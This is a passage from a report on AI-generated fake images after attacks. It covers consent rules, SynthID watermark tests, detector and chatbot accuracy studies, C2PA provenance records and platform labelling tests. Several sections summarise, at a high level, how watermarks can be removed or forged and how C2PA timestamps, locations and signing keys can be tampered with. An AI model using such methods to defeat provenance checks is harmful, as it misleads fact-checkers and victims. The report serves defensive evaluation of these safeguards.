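Under a consent-based system, nobody can be depicted until they agree. OpenAI tried this with Sora's "characters". People who enrolled their face and voice chose who could use them, could withdraw permission at any time, and could see every video in which they appeared, including other users' drafts. A newly wounded survivor who had never enrolled would have been protected without having to do anything. But by March 2026 Sora also accepted uploaded photographs of other people if the user declared that those people had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, which were necessary because someone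 willing to fake a victim's injuries would also lie about consent. The *Content Policy* of Luma AI, another generator company, also requires users to promise that they have permission for any likeness they upload.

When Meta launched Muse Image on 7 July 2026, it briefly let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and place that person in a generated scene. Account holders had to opt out to prevent this and received no notice when someone used their pictures. Opting out did not delete images already made, TechSpot reported. Meta excluded accounts belonging to under-18s but didn't explain what would happen to a child shown in an adult's public post, according to eWeek's *Meta’s Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*. Digital Camera World's *Instagram’s controversial AI won’t just copy your face* describes a writer's test of three accounts. The tool refused to depict the writer,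 whose settings blocked reuse, but produced a close likeness of a person whose settings allowed it.

If Meta had kept the feature, forgers could have used images of anyone named in the news after an attack before that person knew the setting existed. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA called anything short of a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, and Meta (2026) conceded in an update to its launch announcement that it had "missed the mark". CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists impersonation among the concerns behind the backlash and recommends genuine opt-in. According to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers* (2026), users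 can still upload their own photographs of a specific person to the tool, so the withdrawal only made it less convenient to generate images of that person.

Requiring strict consent would create problems that the entertainment industry's campaign for it tends to overlook. Politicians could veto cartoons of themselves, and a newsroom could not reconstruct a killing without permission from the officer who fired. The dead can't consent to a memorial portrait, so the company would have to decide which relative speaks for them.

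Software could check consent instead of taking the user's word for it. In 2025 Meta had a version of this for people who wanted AI pictures of themselves. Meta (2025) says the system converts the user's uploaded photographs and a set of live selfies into numerical summaries of the face, compares them, and deletes the summaries within seconds. If every uploaded portrait were checked this way and users could edit only their own face, the rule would protect even victims nobody had heard of, because the system wouldn't need to know who they were. It would also prevent people from restoring a photograph of their grandmother. Users would have to give up some privacy, and Meta's terms required them to waive claims under the biometric privacy laws of Illinois and Texas.

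The alternative is to keep the faces of known victims on file and block any image that matches one. That means collecting biometric data from people in hospital, or from the families of the dead. It also produces false matches. If the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 100,000 and the file held 500 victims, it would block about one in every 200 portraits of other people. It would also block relatives making memorial images, because those would match correctly.

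A generator can restrict particular edits without identifying anyone. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that in January 2026, after the scandal over sexualised images, xAI announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. A similar restriction could cover adding or removing wounds, blood, bandages and weapons in a realistic photograph of a person. It would clearly have applied to the Bondi hospital picture. The make-up scene is harder to cover because the model put a real man's face into a new setting, and the filter would have to treat fake blood on an uploaded face the same way as an injury.

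This design seems the most promising, since satire seldom depends on a realistic bandage. It would obstruct people such as medical trainers, film crews, and families who want the tubes edited out of a last photograph taken in hospital. It would also fail to block some images. IBTimes UK reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women months after xAI's pledge.

Companies could also tighten their filters for a few days after an attack, for instance by refusing realistic pictures of the place and the people reported hurt. Midjourney's block on Biden and Trump was a similar temporary rule, but election dates are known in advance. The Bondi fake was circulating by the day after the shooting, so staff would have had to notice the attack, decide that it qualified and change the filters overnight. The rule would also stop illustrators, cartoonists and mourners from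 making pictures of the beach while it lasted.

Someone would also have to decide which events the rules cover. Few people would object to special protection for the victims at Bondi. But after the strike on the school in Minab, governments disputed who was responsible and whether pictures of the damage were real. A company would have seemed to be taking a side whether or not it applied its atrocity rules.

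## Laboratory tests of watermarks, detectors and chatbots

The maker of an image generator can watermark its pictures, so that fakes its filters miss can still be identified as AI-generated. In laboratory tests, Google's watermark almost always survives ordinary editing, while software that judges pictures by their appearance often does little better than guessing. The main weakness of watermarking is that many image models don't add a watermark.

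### How SynthID marks a picture

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system that Google DeepMind built to mark the output of all Google's image models. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. The encoder works on the finished picture, so other companies can use it with their own models. Marking and checking take four steps:

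1. The image model produces a picture.
2. The encoder alters the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice.
3. When somebody later checks a copy, the decoder calculates a score from its pixels. A higher score means stronger evidence of the mark.
4. The system compares the score with a threshold and reports a mark if the score is above it.

The developers train the networks to cope with everyday editing. Write x for an image, f for the encoder, g for the decoder and τ for a random change such as a crop. Training searches for the encoder and decoder that give the lowest average value of

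loss(g(τ(f(x))), "marked") + loss(g(τ(x)), "unmarked"), with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The first term penalizes missing a mark after the image has changed, and the second penalizes finding a mark that isn't there. The condition at the end keeps the mark invisible by limiting d, which measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, to at most ε. A larger ε would make the mark easier to detect, but people might start to see it.

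Lowering the threshold helps the system catch marks that heavy editing has nearly destroyed, but it also makes the system flag more photographs that never had a mark. The developers set the threshold after training by running the decoder on images they already know to be marked or unmarked. They can also leave a middle range of scores for which the system gives no verdict.

Google's public tools sometimes give no verdict. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, this can happen when a picture is too simple to hold a mark or when an edit is very small. Small edits are a concern with fabricated evidence because they can change most of a photograph's apparent meaning. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life, for example, someone altered a tiny part of a photograph to make the Secret Service agents smile.

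The mark can also carry a short message, called a payload. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. Gowal and colleagues explain that payloads are needed to tell apart different companies using the same system, which is presumably how a checking tool distinguishes a picture made with ChatGPT from one made with Gemini.

### How well the mark survives editing

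Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the partner version, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They chose realistic photographs because they consider them the most likely source of misinformation. After adding the mark, they applied 30 everyday changes, first at random strengths and then at the most severe strength they considered reasonable. They set the threshold so that, on average, the decoder would wrongly find a mark in one in 1,000 unmarked images, even after the severe changes. They tested seven other watermarks the same way.

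| Type of change | SynthID-O marks found, random strength | SynthID-O marks found, severe strength | Best of seven other watermarks, severe strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100% |
| Overlaid text or logos | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Spatial | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.0% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.1% | 56.0% |
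| All types | 99.98% | 99.7% | 83.4% |

The paper doesn't give separate figures for cropping, compression and resizing, the most common changes to pictures online. Cropping presumably belongs to the spatial group and compression to the quality group. The main test resized every photograph to 512 by 512 pixels. In a second test, which kept the photographs at their original sizes, SynthID-O still found more than 97% of the watermarks after severe changes.

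Several of the older watermarks did nearly as well as SynthID-O or slightly better against noise and compression, but spatial changes defeated most of them. StegaStamp kept only about 15% of its marks after severe spatial changes, and it was also the easiest to see. To test visibility, the researchers asked people to look for flaws in pictures and collected 10,000 ratings for each watermark, half of marked pictures and half of unmarked ones. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws. It was therefore both hard to see and durable, which is difficult to achieve because more visible marks are generally more durable.

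These results are impressive, but Google DeepMind was testing its own product, in a slightly different version from the one that marks Google's pictures. Outsiders have few ways to check the results. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that European law now requires AI companies to mark what their systems generate, but does not require a shared test or an independent audit of the marks. The cases are at least consistent with Google's figures, since newsrooms could still read the mark in reposted copies of the Bondi picture.

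A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 is negligible for a journalist checking twenty pictures, but it would be a serious problem for a platform that checked everything. If a service ran the decoder on ten million genuine photographs, it would wrongly label about 10,000 of them, and after an attack some of those might show real victims. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to eventually check most of what people share on the web. Google may use a stricter threshold in its public tools, but the paper doesn't give it.

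### Deliberate attacks

Gowal and colleagues planned for deliberate attacks on a watermark, which differ from ordinary edits such as cropping a picture to fit a post. Attackers have two main aims. Some want to remove a mark so that a generated picture looks unmarked, and others want to forge one so that a picture appears to come from a model that didn't make it. An attacker might also try to copy the detector or discover the secrets behind the payload as a step towards either aim.

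The designers concluded that perfect security was impossible and tried to make attacks slow and expensive. They trained the system against stronger attacks than they expected, and tied each mark to its picture's content so that it would be hard to transfer to another picture. They also recommend limiting how often anyone can query the detector. Google's help page gives a limit of about ten image checks a day in Gemini, though the reason may be cost as much as security. If a new attack appears, Google can update the decoder at once but can't change the marks in pictures already online.

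Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARKNULL*, defeated Google's watermark in a laboratory test. This probably matters less for fabricated evidence than it sounds, because many forgers don't seem to try to remove watermarks. The people who made the two Bondi pictures and the picture of the robbed couple in Paris left them in. A forger who worries about watermarks can also use a generator that doesn't add them.

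Forged watermarks could do more direct harm to victims. If someone put one on a genuine photograph of a wounded person, an official tool would report that AI had been involved. People claiming that the person was a crisis actor could then cite that report, which would be much more convincing than a screenshot from a free detector. None of the cases described earlier involved a forged watermark. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the company keep a compact record of each picture it generates and accept a watermark only if the picture also matches a record. However, storing the records costs money, and chance matches become more common as the collection grows.

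### Who marks images and who can check them

Google announced SynthID in August 2023, but for more than two years only selected testers could check pictures for it. On 20 November 2025, 24 days before the Bondi attack, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that anyone could upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI had made it. If the attack had happened a month earlier, anyone but Google's testers would have had only the detectors and chatbots that so often got the picture wrong.

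In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it would add the same watermark, SynthID, to images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service. On the same day it released a preview of a public tool that checks images for the watermark and for signed metadata. OpenAI's earlier tool, built in 2024, was a classifier that tried to recognise the company's images. Gowal and colleagues, writing before the two companies became partners, thought the classifier seemed "rather fragile" when images were altered.

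For several months, Google and OpenAI shared a watermark, but Gemini and OpenAI's tool each recognised only their own company's marks. Someone who put a ChatGPT picture into Gemini that summer would have learned that Google's AI hadn't made it, which was true but could easily have been misleading. On 7 October 2026 Google opened a separate website, the SynthID Detector, to everyone. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that it reads marks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The site can also highlight the parts of a picture that carry a mark, which might help with a composite, such as a generated figure pasted into a real photograph.

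Google counted 20 billion watermarked items in November 2025 and more than 100 billion watermarked images and videos by the following May, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the company put the total above 180 billion by October. These figures don't show what share of AI images carry a watermark, because nobody has published a count of all AI-generated images.

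Several large gaps in coverage remain. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as the next company to join, but not xAI, Meta, Midjourney or Black Forest Labs. Some of these companies may add their own marks, as xAI does with a visible logo on some Grok images, but Google doesn't describe its website as reading them. Grok's absence is particularly unfortunate because volunteers often name it in Community Notes and its pictures appear on X, where much of the fabricated evidence spreads.

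Watermarking is harder with open-weight models because it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and a forger running one at home has no reason to cooperate. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) lists self-hosted models and companies that opt out among the standard objections to watermarking.

The law may close some of the gaps. The EU's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks on generated content since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market have until early December 2026 to comply (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*). Rijsbosch and colleagues think wide adoption may be difficult to enforce. The Act also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it visibly, but it exempts those acting in a purely personal capacity, which could include many of the people who post false pictures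 after an attack.

More watermarks could also mean more detectors for fact-checkers to try. According to *Watermarks Without Verification*, roughly 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice, and so promised to provide detection systems. A fact-checker can't run a picture of unknown origin through 190 tools on the night of an attack, so shared detectors like Google's would be useful even if every company obeyed the law.

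### Why a missing mark proves little

A fact-checker learns little from finding no mark, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before running the tool, the fact-checker thinks a picture is 80% likely to be AI-generated. Suppose too that 40% of AI images carry a mark the tool can read, and that 90% of those marks survive until someone checks.

Out of 1,000 such pictures, 800 would be AI-generated and 200 genuine. Of the 800, 320 would have started with a mark, and 288 would still have it. The tool would find nothing in the other 512 AI pictures or in the 200 genuine ones. So among the 712 pictures without a readable mark, 512 would be AI-generated:

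P(AI, given no mark) = 512 ÷ 712 ≈ 72%

The negative result lowers the fact-checker's estimate only from 80% to about 72%. Changing the assumptions shows what would make it more informative.

| AI images that carry a mark | Marks that survive | Chance the picture is AI after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 72% |
| 40% | 100% | 71% |
| 70% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 43% |
| 100% | 90% | 29% |

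Google's watermark already has a 99.7% survival rate, so making it indestructible would barely help fact-checkers. Persuading more companies to use it, including the makers of Grok and Midjourney, would help them much more.

Even the 72% estimate may be too high, because it is based on the assumption that forgers choose image generators the way everyone else does. If forgers prefer generators that refuse fewer requests, and those generators tend not to watermark their images, then fewer than 40% of forgers' fakes will carry a watermark.

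A positive result is far more informative. With one false alarm per 1,000 genuine pictures, the tool would find 288 real marks in the example and on average 0.2 false ones, so any picture it flagged would almost certainly have involved AI. This also depends on the share of AI-generated pictures among those checked. If only ten of the 1,000 pictures were AI-generated, the tool would find about 3.6 real marks and one false one. More than a fifth of the reported marks would be wrong, which is another reason to be careful about scanning whole platforms.

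Google tells users on its help page that if no watermark is found, the picture "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", although it acknowledges on the same page that a mark can disappear after many alterations. OpenAI is more careful, listing four reasons why an image without a detectable signal might still be its own: the metadata was stripped, the watermark was degraded, the image came from an unsupported source, or it predates the signals. OpenAI also warns that finding a signal doesn't show that the picture is accurate or in the right context. Google's wording is more dangerous in a crisis because someone defending a fake could post a screenshot of it, as people did with detector results after Bondi.

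Because watermarks are weak evidence about single items, Susser and colleagues think they are better suited to measuring how much AI content is in circulation. They compare this to testing wastewater for a disease instead of testing each person. A platform could run the decoder over every picture posted about an attack and publish the number of marks it found. The count would miss every unmarked fake, but if the share of AI pictures carrying marks stayed fairly steady, researchers could see whether AI pictures were becoming more common from one attack to the next, which fact-checks and Community Notes can't show.

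### Detectors on videos of crises

A picture without a watermark can only be judged by its contents. AI-image detectors do this by looking for statistical traces that generators leave behind. Google sells a detector called Content Detection, which examines "pixel-level artifacts, noise patterns, and spectral anomalies" and covers other companies' models as well as Google's, according to InfoQ (2026). Its result is an estimate, unlike a reading of SynthID, Google's watermark.

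The most relevant recent test of such tools uses video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) started with 1,830 clips of real events, including wars, natural disasters and accidents. They gave the first frame of each clip and a text description to nine video generators to produce fake footage. A forger could do much the same with a news photograph. The resulting benchmark, RA-Bench, contains 16,056 fake clips alongside the real ones. The researchers removed the sound and converted all the clips to the same video format so that detectors could not use such differences to identify the fakes.

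Building the benchmark also produced some evidence about how often generators refuse requests. Four of the generators were open-source and produced a clip for every real one. The other five were commercial services, whose safety filters rejected some requests, but they returned 8,736 of the 9,150 clips requested, or about 95%. This suggests that commercial filters seldom block requests to continue real footage of a crisis, although many of the scenes were harmless, such as rocket launches, and none of the requests included a false accusation.

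Liang and colleagues first tested seven conventional detectors. They mainly measured the chance that a detector gives a fake clip a higher "fake" score than a real one, which would be 50% with guessing. These detectors had achieved between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public tests. On RA-Bench, they averaged between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on which generator had made the fakes. In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, the result was below 50%, meaning the detector tended to give real clips higher "fake" scores than fake ones.

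The researchers also set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the real clips. The detectors then caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. A program that flagged 5% of clips at random would have caught about 5% of the fakes.

Good results on earlier tests did not predict which detector would do best. UnivFD, a detector that had come second on a public benchmark, fell to sixth, and no detector was best on all nine generators. Newsrooms therefore can't solve the problem by buying the product with the best published score, because they don't know in advance which generator a forger will use.

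General AI models that can interpret video did somewhat better. The best of the ten tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 63.4%, the average of its accuracy on real clips and its accuracy on fake ones. Its score varied by generator, from 54.3% on clips from Seedance 2.0 to 74.5% on clips from LTX. Newer models may do better, but the generators are improving too.

People were also unreliable. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the open-source fakes as generated, but only 52.9% of the commercial ones and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers mistook 633 of the fakes for real footage. Gemini was 54.7% accurate on a test built around these clips, barely above chance. The software was therefore least useful on the fakes that people had the most trouble recognising.

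Sharing made detection harder still. Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a clip as it spreads on social media and tested models specially trained to recognise AI video. The share of fakes these models caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4% under the full simulation. SynthID-O worked almost as well after its designers applied severe changes to marked photographs. The tests aren't directly comparable, because one used video and the other still images, and Google tested its own system. The difference still makes sense, because SynthID-O's encoder adds a signal that its designers trained to survive compression, while a detector has to rely on unintended traces that compression can easily wipe out.

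RA-Bench probably understates how well detectors would do on a random sample of AI videos, because every fake in it begins with a genuine frame. Its results may also apply less to still images. But detectors performed similarly on still images posted on X, catching fewer and fewer of the newer ones.

### Full Fact's trial of chatbots

Many people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real instead of using specialised tools. In February 2026 Full Fact began testing how chatbots answer such questions. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, then asked again after publication to see whether the article had changed the answers.

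In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. In 14 of the 33, at least one chatbot accepted an AI-generated, edited or otherwise fake picture or video as real. Most of the others involved genuine footage that a chatbot assigned to the wrong place, date or event. Several concerned attacks or wars:

- Grok said that an AI picture of burning ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity showed the real scene of an arson attack in Golders Green, London.
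- Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted the fake picture of the children's funeral in Iran.
- ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated.

Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. It also grouped errors by claim, so the number of wrong answers was well above 39. For example, when four models accepted the same fake picture of the Earth from the Artemis II space mission, Full Fact listed it once.

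OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had reached the models through services for software developers, and that ordinary users might have got different answers. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the picture files, which could have affected the results. This criticism seems fair. Shown an AI picture of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT called it "the East Lancs car boot sale". Those answers look like guesses about a picture that the models never opened. But a user who pastes in a link can't tell when this has happened, so a chatbot that can't open a picture should say so.

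Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. However, Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when chatbots could already find Full Fact's articles, so the check doesn't show what Gemini would have told someone on the day a picture appeared. X didn't reply to Full Fact's questions about Grok.

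The second round of questions showed how much the chatbots relied on fact-checkers. After Full Fact published its article on a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window, all the models that had been wrong about the picture corrected their answers. Grok also corrected its answer about the burning ambulances, citing Full Fact's work. But two Gemini models still accepted the Artemis picture as real, Grok still accepted the human chain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated.

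A chatbot that repeats a published fact-check helps people who would never have visited the fact-checker's website. But in the first hours after an attack, when a false picture spreads fastest and users are most likely to ask about it, there is usually no fact-check to repeat.

### A chatbot's opinion and a watermark reading

A watermark detector and a chatbot can give similar answers to the same question, but they produce them differently. The detector performs a fixed calculation on the pixels. Its result does not depend on whether the scene is plausible, what the caption claims or how the user phrased the question, and its designers can measure how often it is wrong. A chatbot combines the content of the picture with information from its training or from the internet, and rewording the question can change its answer. Liang and colleagues found this when they tested the same models on the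 same clips with different prompts. Changing the prompt raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy on fakes from the open-source generators by almost five percentage points.

The plausible film set in the Bondi picture misled ChatGPT and Claude. The decoder found Google's watermark because its detection didn't depend on interpreting the scene.

Gemini makes it easy to confuse a watermark result with a guess, because a single reply may contain both. Kohli and Richardson write that it checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write a reply. The sample reply in Google's announcement of video checks avoids this problem by giving only the watermark results, which are where SynthID appeared in the soundtrack and that the visuals contained none. If Gemini calls a picture AI-generated without mentioning a watermark, the answer may be no more reliable than those in Full Fact's trial.

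## What happens to signed metadata and labels when an image is posted

Journalists found the watermark in the Bondi picture because they looked for it. Most people who see a false picture never check it, so a hidden mark helps them only if the platform reads it and labels the post. Signed metadata could give platforms an easy way to label AI-generated images. In a September 2026 test, however, four large platforms labelled only 36 of 59 AI-generated uploads and stripped most of the metadata from the files.

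### How a C2PA record works

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It is also the name of the group's technical standard, which Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, explain in detail. Making and checking a record takes four steps:

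1. The camera or software that makes a file writes a manifest, a list of statements about how the file came into being and how anyone has edited it.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single byte produces a completely different string. The hash goes into the manifest and ties it to that file.
3. The maker signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the matching public key to the maker's name.
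4. When somebody opens the file, a program called a validator calculates the hash again, compares it with the one in the manifest, and uses the public key to check the signature.

Write F for the original file, F′ for the copy that reaches the viewer, H for the hash function, M for the manifest and s for the signature. The record is valid if

H(F′) = H(F), the hash stored in M, and s is a genuine signature of M

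The first test fails if someone has changed the picture, and the second fails if someone has changed the statements. A forger could write a new manifest but couldn't sign it as the original maker without the maker's secret key.

### A file's history and the event it shows

A valid record identifies who signed a file and what they stated about it, but, as Young and colleagues stress, it doesn't prove that the content is true. A genuine photograph of a make-up artist on a film set could carry a valid record from the camera, and someone could still post it as proof that the victims of an attack were actors.

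The record is more useful for finding out how somebody made a picture. Google's watermark could not show whether the Bondi make-up scene was a wholly new image or an altered photograph. A manifest can show this and list the edits. A trustworthy capture date would also help expose miscaptioned images, such as a photograph from an old war presented as today's news.

Signed photographs could also help victims. If Arsen Ostrovsky's phone had signed his selfie, he could have shown that a camera took it. That would have answered people who called the picture AI-generated, but not those who said the blood was ketchup.

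Most genuine photographs have no signed record, and Young and colleagues worry that people will discredit them for lacking one. The photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz came from people who risked arrest and might have had good reason not to attach a record of the device, time and place.

### Why screenshots and uploads lose the record

The manifest is normally stored in the image file, separately from the pixels. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen into a new file, so the new file doesn't include the manifest. Social media platforms usually compress or resize uploads to make them load quickly, and their software may write the new file without the old metadata. Copying the manifest into the new file wouldn't solve the problem, because the new file has a different hash. The platform would have to add a signed record of its changes.

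According to OpenAI, its images can lose their metadata when they are uploaded, downloaded, converted to another format, resized or screenshotted. People can do all of these things without intending to deceive anyone. Platforms also have a legitimate reason to strip metadata, since the metadata in an ordinary phone photograph can reveal where somebody lives. An invisible watermark has a better chance of surviving because it is in the pixels.

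### The September 2026 upload test

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues, of Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, tested what platforms do with AI-generated files. They used ten popular tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only images or only videos, so there were 17 files in total. The researchers checked each file for ordinary metadata, C2PA records, Google's watermark and OpenAI's own signals. Fifteen files carried at least one machine-readable signal. The other two, both from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark.

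The researchers then posted the files publicly from an empty account and looked for automatic labels 24 hours later. YouTube accepted only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads in total.

| Platform | Images labelled | Videos labelled | All uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | 4 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
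| YouTube | Not accepted | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Total | 16 of 27 | 20 of 32 | 36 of 59 (61%) |

Results also varied widely by tool.

| Tool | Machine-readable signals | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA, SynthID | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | C2PA | 6 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Other metadata | 3 of 4 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 5 of 7 |
| Meta AI | Other metadata | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | C2PA, SynthID | 2 of 3 |
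| Adobe | C2PA | 4 of 7 |
| OpenAI | C2PA, plus SynthID on the image | 4 of 7 |
| Luma | None | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | Other metadata | 1 of 7 |

Images with C2PA records did not always get a label. TikTok lists C2PA metadata as one of its detection methods, but it did not label the OpenAI files or the images from Adobe and Runway, all of which had C2PA records. X labelled everything from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but nothing from Adobe or CapCut. X doesn't disclose how it detects AI content.

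Instagram labelled Luma's image and YouTube labelled Luma's video, although neither file had a machine-readable signal. YouTube may have used an internal detection system that it introduced in May 2026. It lets creators remove labels that this system applies, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This policy seems sensible because AI-image detectors have often mistaken real photographs for fakes.

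The researchers also downloaded the posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were missing from the downloaded files, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still read their own. TikTok consistently added a record of its AI label to the files, and YouTube sometimes did. The other platforms mostly did not, so a labelled picture saved from one of them and posted elsewhere would usually lose its label. This is a serious weakness in labelling fabricated evidence, which moves quickly between services, as the Bondi story did.

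The test was small, with at most one image and one video per tool, all posted from one account in a short period. It was also easier than real life, since the researchers uploaded original files, while many people share screenshots or copies from other platforms. They didn't upload genuine photographs for comparison, so a platform that put an AI label on every picture, including photographs of real victims, would have scored 100%.

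### An earlier test with different results

In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, ran a larger test of fewer generators. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105, or 14%.

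Instagram's labelling rate rose from 14% to 82% in six months. This probably reflects some real improvement, because in September Instagram labelled every file from Google, OpenAI and Meta, the three companies in the earlier test. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because Indicator found that labelling also depended on how it had created a file and which device it uploaded the file from.

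YouTube's overall rate also rose, from about half to 63%, but its rate for OpenAI files fell. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a summary by a news industry standards body, YouTube labelled all the OpenAI files in March but missed the only one it received in September, a video made through OpenAI's testing site for developers. One file can't show that YouTube got worse at recognising OpenAI's output, and the September test used too few files to rank the platforms.

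Some failures began with the image generators. Indicator found that Meta apparently wasn't adding C2PA records to pictures from its AI tool, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta's image in the September test still had only ordinary metadata.

### Labels on posts that people actually see

Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined posts already in circulation. In late August 2026 they searched the same four platforms for 15 words about public risks, including "war", "explosion" and "disaster", and for five words about AI, such as "deepfake". They collected 10,722 posts and classified a random sample of 500 by hand, 400 from the risk searches and 100 from the AI searches.

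The researchers followed the EU's broad definition of a deepfake, which covers realistic false pictures of places and events as well as people. By that definition, 43 of the 400 posts from the risk searches were deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had an AI label. The count includes labels that creators added themselves, although the study's abstract calls the labels "platform-applied". On Instagram and TikTok, where the researchers could tell the two kinds of label apart, creators had added roughly 40% of the AI labels in the full collection.

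The 33% is based on only 43 deepfakes, so if the posts were a simple random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The researchers also counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts had a platform's AI label even though the researchers found no clear signs of AI in them.

The 59 deepfakes with view counts had a median of 160,000 views. Some of them came from the AI searches and some had labels, so the figure doesn't describe the audience for unlabelled deepfakes about risky subjects. The platforms' recommendation systems chose which posts the researchers saw, and probably favoured popular ones. The sample included fabricated war footage and deepfake segments hidden inside longer compilations, but the researchers didn't count how many posts made false claims about an attack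 or disaster.

Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in the post's description, where viewers have to tap to find them. In the full collection, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, as were all of TikTok's and X's. Researchers have tested in experiments whether people pay attention to visible labels.

The platforms' rules for creators also leave gaps. In August 2026 Instagram required people to label realistic AI video and audio, but not still images. X let users label their posts but did not require them to, although it separately bans some kinds of deceptive media. Posting the Bondi make-up picture would therefore have broken TikTok's labelling rule but not Instagram's or X's.

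### What C2PA's critics found

The upload test showed that platforms lose or ignore records. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that the records themselves aren't secure enough. The team, based mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, analysed the C2PA specifications, tested cameras and validators, and concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence.

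If somebody steals or misuses a signing key, the maker can revoke its certificate, but the standard doesn't require validators to check for revocation. One photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still accepted the image and another rejected it, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

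The team also replaced timestamps without validators noticing, and a false date in a record that seems valid could be worse than no date. The standard lets makers leave some information, such as location, outside the protected part of the file so that users can remove it for privacy. The team found that somebody could change the location on a signed photograph and a validator would display the false one. These weaknesses matter most for miscaptioned pictures, whose captions usually give a false date or place.

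Genuine records can also fail the check. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. After an attack, people could post a failed check as evidence that a real photograph was fake, much as they posted detector results after Bondi.

Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to require checks for revoked certificates, protect the whole file and commission independent audits of certified products, whose makers now largely vouch for them. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, included some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

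None of the documented cases of fabricated evidence involved a forged C2PA record. Forgers have had little reason to make one because platforms discard most records and few viewers look for them. If platforms started displaying C2PA records prominently, forgers would have more reason to fake them, so the standard's weaknesses need fixing first.

### Combining the record with a watermark

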